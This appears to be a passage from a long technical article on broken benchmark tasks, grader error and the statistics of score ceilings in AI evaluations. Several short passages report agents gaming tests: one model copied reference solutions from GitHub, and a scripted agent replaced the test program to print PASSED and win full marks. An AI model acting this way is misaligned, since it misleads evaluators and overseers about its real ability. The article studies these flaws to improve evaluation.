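OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later because of its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. In the audit, an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task in its code repository, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI summarised the two results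 as about 30% of the benchmark's tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more broken tasks.

Two later papers counted the faults in the same 731 tasks differently. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for tests that demand something the task leaves open. Two language models from different companies read each task's description and tests, and a task counted only if both flagged it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Scale AI, the benchmark's developer, set out to repair the benchmark and counted every task they changed individually or removed.

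| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Tasks out of 731 | Maximum if nobody could pass them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | Broken tasks | 200 (27%) | 73% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 (34%) | 66% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details | 258 (35%) | 65% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 (66%) | 34% |

Auditors also make errors. Aggarwal and Hu tested their pair of models on tasks already known to be flawed or sound. The pair caught 35 of 45 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that others had repaired for over-strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the 35% in the table to about 42%, if the specificity measured on SWE-bench Verified also holds for SWE-Bench Pro.

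### Why scores rose above the apparent cap

None of the maximums in the table's last column was a real limit. According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified, where the ten best agents together solve 91% of the tasks, about 37 more tasks than the apparent maximum of 83.6% based on the audit.

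One explanation is that the tasks counted as broken include some whose tests barely check the requested feature. These tasks are easier to pass than they should be, so they don't lower scores. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. Excluding these tasks from the broken share raises the apparent cap to 75% or 77%. The best score was still higher, so weak tests cannot be the whole explanation.

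A model can pass even a test that accepts only one particular fix if it saw that fix in training. This can happen on SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from public code repositories that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

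Agents can also look up answers during the test. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so a copied answer doesn't prove that the model couldn't have found its own. Failing the other 114 lowers its score by almost 16 points on a 731-task benchmark.

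Some agents pass tests by guessing requirements that the task description leaves out. Human reviewers found no problem with four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged. The tests for these tasks required details that the description had left open, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, yet nearly all the leading agents passed. They had made the same choice as the original programmer, presumably because it was the conventional one.

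In the formula, weak tests lower Sp, while leaks and good guesses raise Se for the agents that benefit from them. The share of broken tasks therefore estimates how many tasks give unreliable verdicts. It is not a hard cap on the score, because those verdicts can err in either direction. The best observed score can exceed the reachable maximum, because an agent that copies the reference solution passes some strict tests that a perfect, honest programmer who has never seen it will fail. An attack on the grader can raise the score even further. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that left the source code alone and replaced the Python program with one that printed PASSED, and the original grader gave it full marks.

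### Repairs that lifted the ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, too low for a ceiling to be a concern. By January 2026 the first faults were affecting results. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two in its changelog. In one problem, the grader had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and two of the models solved the problem after Epoch AI corrected it.

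According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI then found more errors than it had expected, and Epoch AI began a full audit. The language models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

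Those 19 problems were 38% of the old Tier 4. If all of them had rejected right answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally don't count, so 97.6% is consistent with 40 right answers out of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own models' scores call for some caution. But Anthropic's Fable 5 also scored far above 62%.

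In *TheoPhysEval*, an apparent ceiling disappeared during marking, when errors in the reference solutions were corrected. Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After correction, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

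No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. This failure is hard to interpret because the intended solution depends on a play on the question's wording. The reachable maximum of *TheoPhysEval* is 50 if a perfect physicist should have recognised the wordplay, and 49 if not.

Software tests can change just as much. Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro has 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. When they changed a task's instructions, another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve it using only the new text. In the final set, the reference solutions passed every task and an empty solution failed every task. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% without network access. The difference from the 80.3% scored on the old version can't be attributed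 to the repairs alone, because a different model got that score and Opus 5 may be better. But 99.4% rules out a reachable maximum near 80% on the repaired version.

Aggarwal and Hu retested 2,186 patches, or proposed code changes, that had failed on SWE-bench Verified tasks with over-strict tests. They used a language model to loosen the tests, and 61% of the same patches then passed. Counting those patches would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 entries on the leaderboard, raising scores by up to 12 points.

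### When blaming the test becomes an excuse

An obvious objection to this view is that it lets a developer explain away any failure. Benchmarks of this size nearly always contain faults. Someone who looks for them only where a favoured model has failed will remove its failures but keep its undeserved passes, which raises its score whether or not it deserved a higher one.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large this effect could be. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. But on four of the six benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, they removed 86 of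 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored nothing would by itself have raised the score to 82%, so the rise is not independent evidence that the model is good at physics. The argument has to rest on the physicists' verdicts on the individual questions.

The auditors removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which may also have favoured that model over others. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 3 points.

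Ansari and colleagues' work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They repaired 29, kept 20 as they were and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and this time removing failed questions cannot account for the gain. Some real failures remained after the audits. In one problem from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol found three correct factors in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

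Agents can also wrongly attribute their failures to the problems themselves. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra failed three further *TheoPhysEval* problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible.

Repairs can also loosen tests too much. To check their 61% figure, Aggarwal and Hu forced the language model to loosen tests on tasks that neither of their judges had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Some of the 61% probably also passed because almost any loosening lets some wrong patches through.

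The best reply to the objection is to audit passes as well as failures. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs, and a review finds that 60% of its failures were actually correct. Correcting only those failures gives an estimated true rate of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 92%. If a review of the passes then finds that 20% of them were wrong, the true rate is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 76%. Auditing only the failures would therefore raise a score that should have gone down.

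The figure of 20% is realistic. Aggarwal and Hu cite earlier work in which stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. Dan and colleagues describe another repair of SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocked access to leaked solutions and revised 102 tasks. After this repair, 186 of one model's results changed from pass to fail and 15 changed from fail to pass.

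METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers whether they would accept patches written for SWE-bench tasks. Because maintainers can also reject good work, METR showed them the human-written reference patches too, and they accepted 68% of these. METR treats that figure as the reachable maximum and divides by it, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged about 24 points lower than the automatic grader's. Maintainers may reject a patch that works, for instance because it is badly written, so the gap does not only reflect wrong solutions.

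How carefully passing runs need checking depends on how easily a wrong run can pass. The final answers in *TheoPhysEval* are numbers that an agent can hardly guess, so a wrong calculation will rarely match the key, and checking mainly the failures is less risky than it is with software tests. But a few of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and an agent that makes the same mistake as the key will get full marks. A right number also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems between them, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

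## What a confidence interval can show about a ceiling

A ceiling may be holding down an agent's score even when the confidence interval around its pass rate excludes 1. Because audits are slow, people may look for a ceiling in the scores themselves, and a common argument wrongly takes such an interval to show that the agent still has room to improve and that no ceiling is limiting its score.

Suppose an agent passes 180 of 200 runs. Its score is 0.90, and Wilson's method, explained below, gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.93. This interval excludes 1, but so does the interval for 199 passes out of 200, which runs from 0.972 to 0.999. An agent with a true pass rate of exactly 1 never fails, so one genuine failure rules out that rate. The Wilson interval excludes 1 whenever there is at least one failure, so the exclusion shows only that the agent failed at least once.

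### The reachable maximum inside the interval

To assess a ceiling, the relevant comparison is between the interval and the reachable maximum. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.92, a perfect agent will score 0.92 on average, which lies inside the interval. Such an agent would pass 180 or fewer of its 200 runs about 18% of the time. The result therefore fits both an agent that never actually fails and one that could still gain several points.

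Correcting the interval for grader error leads to the same conclusion. With a specificity of 0.97, the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the lower end to (0.851 − 0.03)/0.89, or 0.92, and the upper end to (0.934 − 0.03)/0.89, or 1.02, which must be capped at 1. The corrected interval includes 1, so the same 200 runs no longer rule out a perfect agent.

An interval is still informative if it lies entirely above or below the claimed reachable maximum. With 194 passes out of 200, the interval would be 0.936 to 0.986, and a claimed maximum of 0.92 would have to be wrong for this agent. If the upper end is below the reachable maximum, the agent has headroom. For example, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, added misleading entries, with labels such as "[official]", to the lists of tools from which agents choose. Over 1,000 trials, the upper bound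 on the agent's success rate was about 0.20. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds, so grader errors accumulate. But even a grader that wrongly rejected 8% of good choices, independently each time, would give a perfect agent a success rate of 0.92^10, or about 0.43, which is well above the bound.

### The grader's error rates are estimates too

The correction above treated 0.92 and 0.97 as exact, but testers estimate them from a calibration set. Suppose humans have marked 200 other runs, and the grader passed 92 of the 100 correct ones and failed 97 of the 100 incorrect ones. The 95% intervals for the grader's sensitivity and for the reachable maximum then both run from 0.85 to 0.96.

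Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula for the standard error of the corrected rate p:

SE² = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here s is the observed rate over n runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-marked runs that were incorrect and correct. In the example, the first term in the square brackets is 0.00045, the second is almost zero and the third is 0.00070, so uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity matters more than the limited number of agent runs. The standard error rises from 2.4 points to 3.8, and with Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments the interval becomes 0.91 to 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for uncertainty about the grader by simulation, drawing new values of the sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times.

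Adding agent runs shrinks only the first term, so even with unlimited runs the standard error would still be 3.0 points. To reduce the calibration's contribution to 2 points either way, humans would have to mark about 850 correct runs. Marking more incorrect runs would hardly help, because (1 − p)² is close to zero for an agent near the top. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, followed by an uneven split of the marking between correct and incorrect runs.

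When the grader is weak, Se + Sp − 1 is small, and dividing by it also magnifies the standard error. In Fiedler's simulations, a method that avoids this division and instead uses the grader's verdicts to adjust a human-marked average deteriorated more gradually.

A perfect calibration record is also misleading. If the grader passed all 30 correct runs in the calibration sample, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the third term becomes zero, although the true sensitivity could be as low as 0.89. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this mistake by giving each error rate a probability distribution, even where the calibration set contained no missed cases. In its worked example, the correction reduced an apparent difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which includes zero.

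Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with blood tests. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, objected that surveys of COVID-19 treated test accuracy as known, although it never is. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four classical intervals for the corrected rate, three of which assume known error rates. The fourth, from Rogan and Gladen, allows for estimated rates but is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

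### Why the textbook interval breaks near a bound

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1, even if the grader is perfect. For 50 passes out of 50, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. For 48 out of 50, the interval runs from 0.906 to 1.014, past the highest possible rate. With 14 or more runs, the interval extends past 1 whenever there are one, two or three failures.

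The fault lies in calculating the standard error at the observed score. An agent with a true rate of 0.95 would vary by about 3 points from one set of 50 runs to the next, and its perfect score in one of them doesn't remove that variation. Wilson's method, from 1927, tests each candidate rate with the standard error that the candidate itself would produce, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the score. The result is

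[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the pass rate at which k or more passes in n runs would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the pass rate at which k or fewer would have the same chance. These ends are the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k), two members of a standard family of distributions over the range 0 to 1. When all n runs pass, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n) and the upper end is 1.

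A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before any runs. If every rate is equally plausible at first, the distribution after k passes in n runs is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Unlike the other intervals, this one can be read as containing the rate with 95% probability, given the prior.

| Passes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
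|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 0.858–0.942 | 0.851–0.934 | 0.850–0.938 | 0.851–0.934 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.906–1.014 | 0.865–0.989 | 0.863–0.995 | 0.865–0.988 |
| 50 of 50 | 1–1 | 0.929–1 | 0.929–1 | 0.930–0.9995 |

The last cell of the table is another problem for the argument that relies on an interval excluding 1. This Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, so it excludes 1 even when the agent has never failed.

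Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also fell short of its nominal coverage. It gives a perfect score an interval of zero width, because resampling 50 passes always produces 50 passes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the textbook error bars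 had zero width for some models and extended beyond the scale for others.

These averages cover the whole range of true rates, so they don't show how bad the textbook interval is near the top. An agent with a true rate of 0.98 passes all of 50 runs about 36% of the time, and the textbook interval is then the single point 1, which misses 0.98. The textbook interval's coverage is therefore only 64%, compared with 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 98% for Clopper–Pearson.

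Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) also describes Wilson's as a common choice for general use. Two other papers recommend different methods. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) reports that an adjusted Clopper–Pearson interval is shorter and more accurate if the analyst believes beforehand that the rate is close to 0 or 1, but has poor coverage if that belief is wrong. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) favours adding two invented passes and two invented failures before applying the textbook formula. That does well on average, but for 50 passes out of 50 it gives an interval of 0.913 to 1.013, which again extends above the maximum possible rate of 1. Near a ceiling, Wilson's interval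 is the safer default, and Clopper–Pearson suits cases where guaranteed coverage matters more than a narrow interval.

### Runs without a single failure

When an event never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − r)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. If an agent passes 50 of 50 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 6%, so its pass rate is above about 94%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses a formula that lets the analyst choose the confidence level. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

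The rule of three also works at the bottom of the scale, where testers want to show that an agent never misbehaves. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, an evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components. The exact upper limit on its false alarm rate was 13.9% (the rule of three would give 15%), which was acceptable because the protocol's tolerance had been set at 20% in advance. The paper doesn't claim that the evaluator never raises false alarms.

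Requiring zero events is a poor filter for events this rare. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in exams of 100 episodes and failed any skill that triggered a safety abort. Zero aborts in 100 episodes gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the abort rate (slightly more than 3/100 because the interval is two-sided). A skill that really aborts in 1% of episodes would pass such an exam 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 3% would pass 5% of the time. One skill that passed later aborted in use.

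Testers need 30,000 harmless runs to show that a rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any testing budget, there is a true rate of harm below which no set of harmless runs within that budget is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The paper concludes that in such cases the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

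A count of zero flags also depends on how well the detector works. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked before interpreting a count of zero. If 300 runs produce no flags, the 95% upper confidence limit on the flagging rate is about 1%. If the detector catches only 80% of cheating, the limit on the cheating rate rises to about 1.25%.

A perfect score can also count as strong evidence against a supposed ceiling. If the grader passed only 92% of correct runs, even an agent that was always correct would pass 50 of 50 just 1.5% of the time (0.92^50).

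### What repeated runs can and cannot buy

All these formulas assume independent runs, but testers often run the same tasks several times. Suppose the 200 runs were 40 tasks with five attempts each, and the agent passed 36 tasks every time and failed the other four every time. The score is still 0.90, but there are only 40 independent observations to support a claim about new tasks of the same kind. The Wilson interval for 36 of 40 is 0.77 to 0.96, more than twice as wide as the interval for 200 independent runs.

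Real results are often not far from this extreme. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (σ² + μ/R)/N.

N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs per problem. σ² measures how much the success rate differs from problem to problem, and μ measures how much results vary between runs of the same problem. Running each problem more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from μ.

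Repeating runs on the same problems narrows the interval only a little. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest pass rate at 86.7%, σ² was 0.077 and μ was 0.039. Its standard error is 3.4 points with one run per problem and 2.9 with five, and would be 2.8 with unlimited runs. Doubling the number of problems, with one run each, would reduce it to 2.4. Across the models, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 14% in the median case and 23% at most.

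Counting every run as a separate observation gives the wrong interval, whether the claim is about these 99 problems only or about new problems. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that interval is 6.0 points wide, but the right width is 3.5 points for these problems and 11.9 points for new ones. If faults in specific tasks limit the maximum reachable score, that ceiling is specific to those tasks, so the narrower interval is the relevant one. The wider interval is relevant to whether the agent would also level off on other tasks.

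Repeating runs is more useful when new problems are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a second run per problem becomes worthwhile once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88 runs. They recommend starting with two or three runs per problem, mainly to measure σ² and μ. Their figures come from one benchmark and a setting that made the models' answers fairly predictable. Repetition would be more useful if the answers were less predictable.

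Repeated runs also help locate a possible ceiling. In the example with 40 tasks, all 20 failures come from four tasks, so an auditor knows which ones to check. If the answer keys for all four are wrong, the highest reachable score on this test is 0.90, and the agent has reached it. If the failures had been spread over many tasks, faulty keys would be a less likely explanation, because a faulty key usually rejects the same correct answer every time. But repeated runs can't distinguish a broken task from one the agent can't do.

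### Three tests and the runs they need

The word "ceiling" can refer to three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the true pass rate equals the theoretical maximum. A single genuine failure refutes this, so the test is to check by hand that at least one failure is real. The second is that the agent is below the reachable maximum, which requires the upper end of the interval to lie below that value. The third, which is usually the one that matters in practice, is that the remaining headroom is too small to care about.

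*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that failing to find a difference can mean either that there is no difference worth mentioning or that the data are too few or too noisy to detect one. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. The analyst states the smallest difference that matters, called the margin, and then tries to reject every difference at least that large. The usual procedure runs two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction, and succeeds when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

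Showing that an agent has little headroom below a reachable maximum takes only one of the two one-sided tests used for equivalence, because there is no need to rule out a score far above the maximum. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this one-sided variant. If the reachable maximum is 0.92 and the margin is 5 points, the lower end of the 90% confidence interval must be above 0.87 to show that the headroom is smaller than the margin.

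For 180 passes out of 200, that lower end is 0.86, so the data don't show that the headroom is below 5 points. They also don't show that there is any headroom, because 0.92 is inside the interval. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. A tester who had chosen a 10-point margin in advance could have declared the agent close enough to the maximum.

The table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. It uses standard approximations and assumes independent runs and a reachable maximum known to be exactly 0.92. For the tests against the theoretical maximum, the pass rate is the share of runs that really succeed.

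| What the test should show | True pass rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is not 1 | 0.90 | 16 |
| The rate is not 1 | 0.98 | 80 |
| The rate is below 0.92 | 0.82 | 60 |
| The rate is below 0.92 | 0.87 | 213 |
| The rate is below 0.92 | 0.90 | 1,221 |
| Headroom is under 5 points | 0.92 | 245 |
| Headroom is under 5 points | 0.90 | 722 |
| Headroom is under 2 points | 0.92 | 1,303 |
| Headroom is under 1 point | 0.92 | 4,887 |

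Ruling out a perfect rate takes few runs, which may be why people stop there. The other claims need more runs as the differences shrink, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. Singh (2026) found the same relationship in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* when calculating how many test items it takes to show that a compressed model matches its original. Singh's formula uses the one-sided value for the chance of success, which is right for headroom. For a two-sided comparison of equally good models, the formula gives only about a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%, and Lakens's formula would require 39% more items.

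The maximum of 0.92 is also uncertain. If it comes from 100 hand-marked correct runs, no number of agent runs would give much more than a 50% chance of showing that an agent at the maximum has under 5 points of headroom. With 1,000 agent runs, about 240 hand-marked correct runs would give an 80% chance. A tester who already has several hundred agent runs will often learn more about a ceiling by paying for human marking than by running the agent again.

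The margin has to come from the decision at hand. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of result would change what people do, and they accept that different people will answer differently. When no such standard exists, Lakens allows researchers to use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This rule is risky near a ceiling because a small test gets a wide margin, so researchers could conclude that an agent has reached the ceiling when it still has several points to gain. Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse. The 180 passes exclude headroom of more than about 6 points, so someone could then set the margin at 6 points and claim success. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls figures of this kind exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. Researchers rarely state a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence between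 compressed and original models, and none had a margin declared in advance.

To show a ceiling, an equivalence test also has to compare the score with a maximum. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate how far the answers of ten models departed from expert reference answers, on a scale where 100% is the greatest possible departure. Eight models scored between 78% and 81%. All 28 pairs among them were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 were equivalent within 3. The article calls the 78–81% band a ceiling, but the tests compared the models only with one another, so they don't rule out that a worse model could have scored 95%.

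## What a sweep can show about a ceiling

A confidence interval describes an agent at one setting, and judging a ceiling from it requires a figure for the reachable maximum. A tester can look for a ceiling without that figure by running a sweep. The tester picks a setting that should change the behaviour, such as the time an agent may spend on a task, varies it in steps while holding everything else fixed, and checks whether the index keeps changing. The results tend to follow one of four patterns, shown here with invented scores.

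| Pattern | Scores at four settings | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at the top | 0.80, 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | The behaviour now occurs every time, and the tendency behind it may or may not still be growing |
| Flat below the top | 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | Something limits the score: the agent, the task or the grader |
| Still rising | 0.50, 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 | The index still responds, and any ceiling lies further on |
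| Flat throughout | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 | The setting does nothing, or the index was already at its limit, or opposite effects cancel out |

### A curve with a free upper limit

To estimate where a sweep levels off, a tester can fit the curve

y = c/(1 + exp(−b(x − m))).

Here x is the setting, y is the score, c is the score's upper limit, b controls how steeply the score rises, and m is the setting at which it reaches half of c. The ordinary logistic curve fixes c at 1, while this version estimates it from the data. If a grader rejects 10% of correct runs and accepts no wrong ones, c will be 0.90 even for an agent whose true success rate rises to 1.

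Suppose two sweeps over the settings 0, 1, 2 and 3 give these scores:

| Setting | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A reader can work out the limits by hand from the reciprocals, 1/y. On this curve, each equal step in x reduces 1/y by a constant fraction of the previous reduction. In series A the reciprocals are 2.00, 1.37, 1.19 and 1.14, so the reductions are 0.63, 0.18 and 0.05, each about 0.3 times the one before. All later reductions would add up to about 0.02, so the reciprocal approaches 1.11 and the score approaches 0.90. In series B the reductions are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.08, each about 0.36 times the one before, and the score approaches 1.

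The series are indistinguishable after two settings. The curve has three unknowns, so two scores fit any limit above 0.73. A steep rise to a limit of 0.75 and a gentle rise to a limit of 1 both match them exactly. If each score comes from 200 runs, the 4-point gap at the third setting is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, and the 7-point gap at the fourth is about 2.5 standard errors.

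### Reporting an interval for the limit

An estimated limit needs an interval as much as a pass rate does. One standard method uses the likelihood, the probability that a curve gives to the observed numbers of passes. For each candidate value of c, the tester refits b and m. The 95% interval contains every candidate for which twice the logarithm of the likelihood is within 3.84 of its best value. For series A, with independent runs, the method gives:

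| Settings | Runs at each | Total runs | 95% interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100 | 400 | 0.82–1 |
| 0 to 3 | 200 | 800 | 0.84–1 |
| 0 to 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 0 to 5 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.87–0.93 |

The last row uses the scores the curve predicts for the two extra settings, 0.892 and 0.896. If those predictions are right, adding these settings further past the bend narrows the interval as much as running the original settings five times as often, at less than a third of the cost.

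A full report of the second row would read "upper limit 0.90, 95% interval 0.84 to 1, logistic curve, four settings, 200 runs each". Without the interval, a reader would take 0.90 for an established ceiling, although the data are also compatible with a limit of 1. A tester who had decided in advance to ask only whether the limit is below 1 could use a one-sided test, which would narrowly reject a limit of 1 (p ≈ 0.03). With 200 runs per setting, the interval for series B is 0.93 to 1, which overlaps the interval for series A.

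### Cooperation as similarity varies

Behavioural sweeps often produce flat stretches at 0% or 100%. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine language models on the prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Two players each earn 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other does. The researchers told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and took ten samples at each level.

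Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every level, and its cooperation rose slowly. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% cooperation when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT 5.4 mini defected at all eleven levels, and no model cooperated fully at every level.

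For the six that reached 100%, the incentive to cooperate keeps growing while the cooperation rate stays flat. Suppose the other agent copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more once s exceeds 0.5. Its advantage, 2s − 1, is 0.2 points at 60% similarity and 1 point at 100%. A cooperation rate already at 100% can't rise to reflect this fivefold increase.

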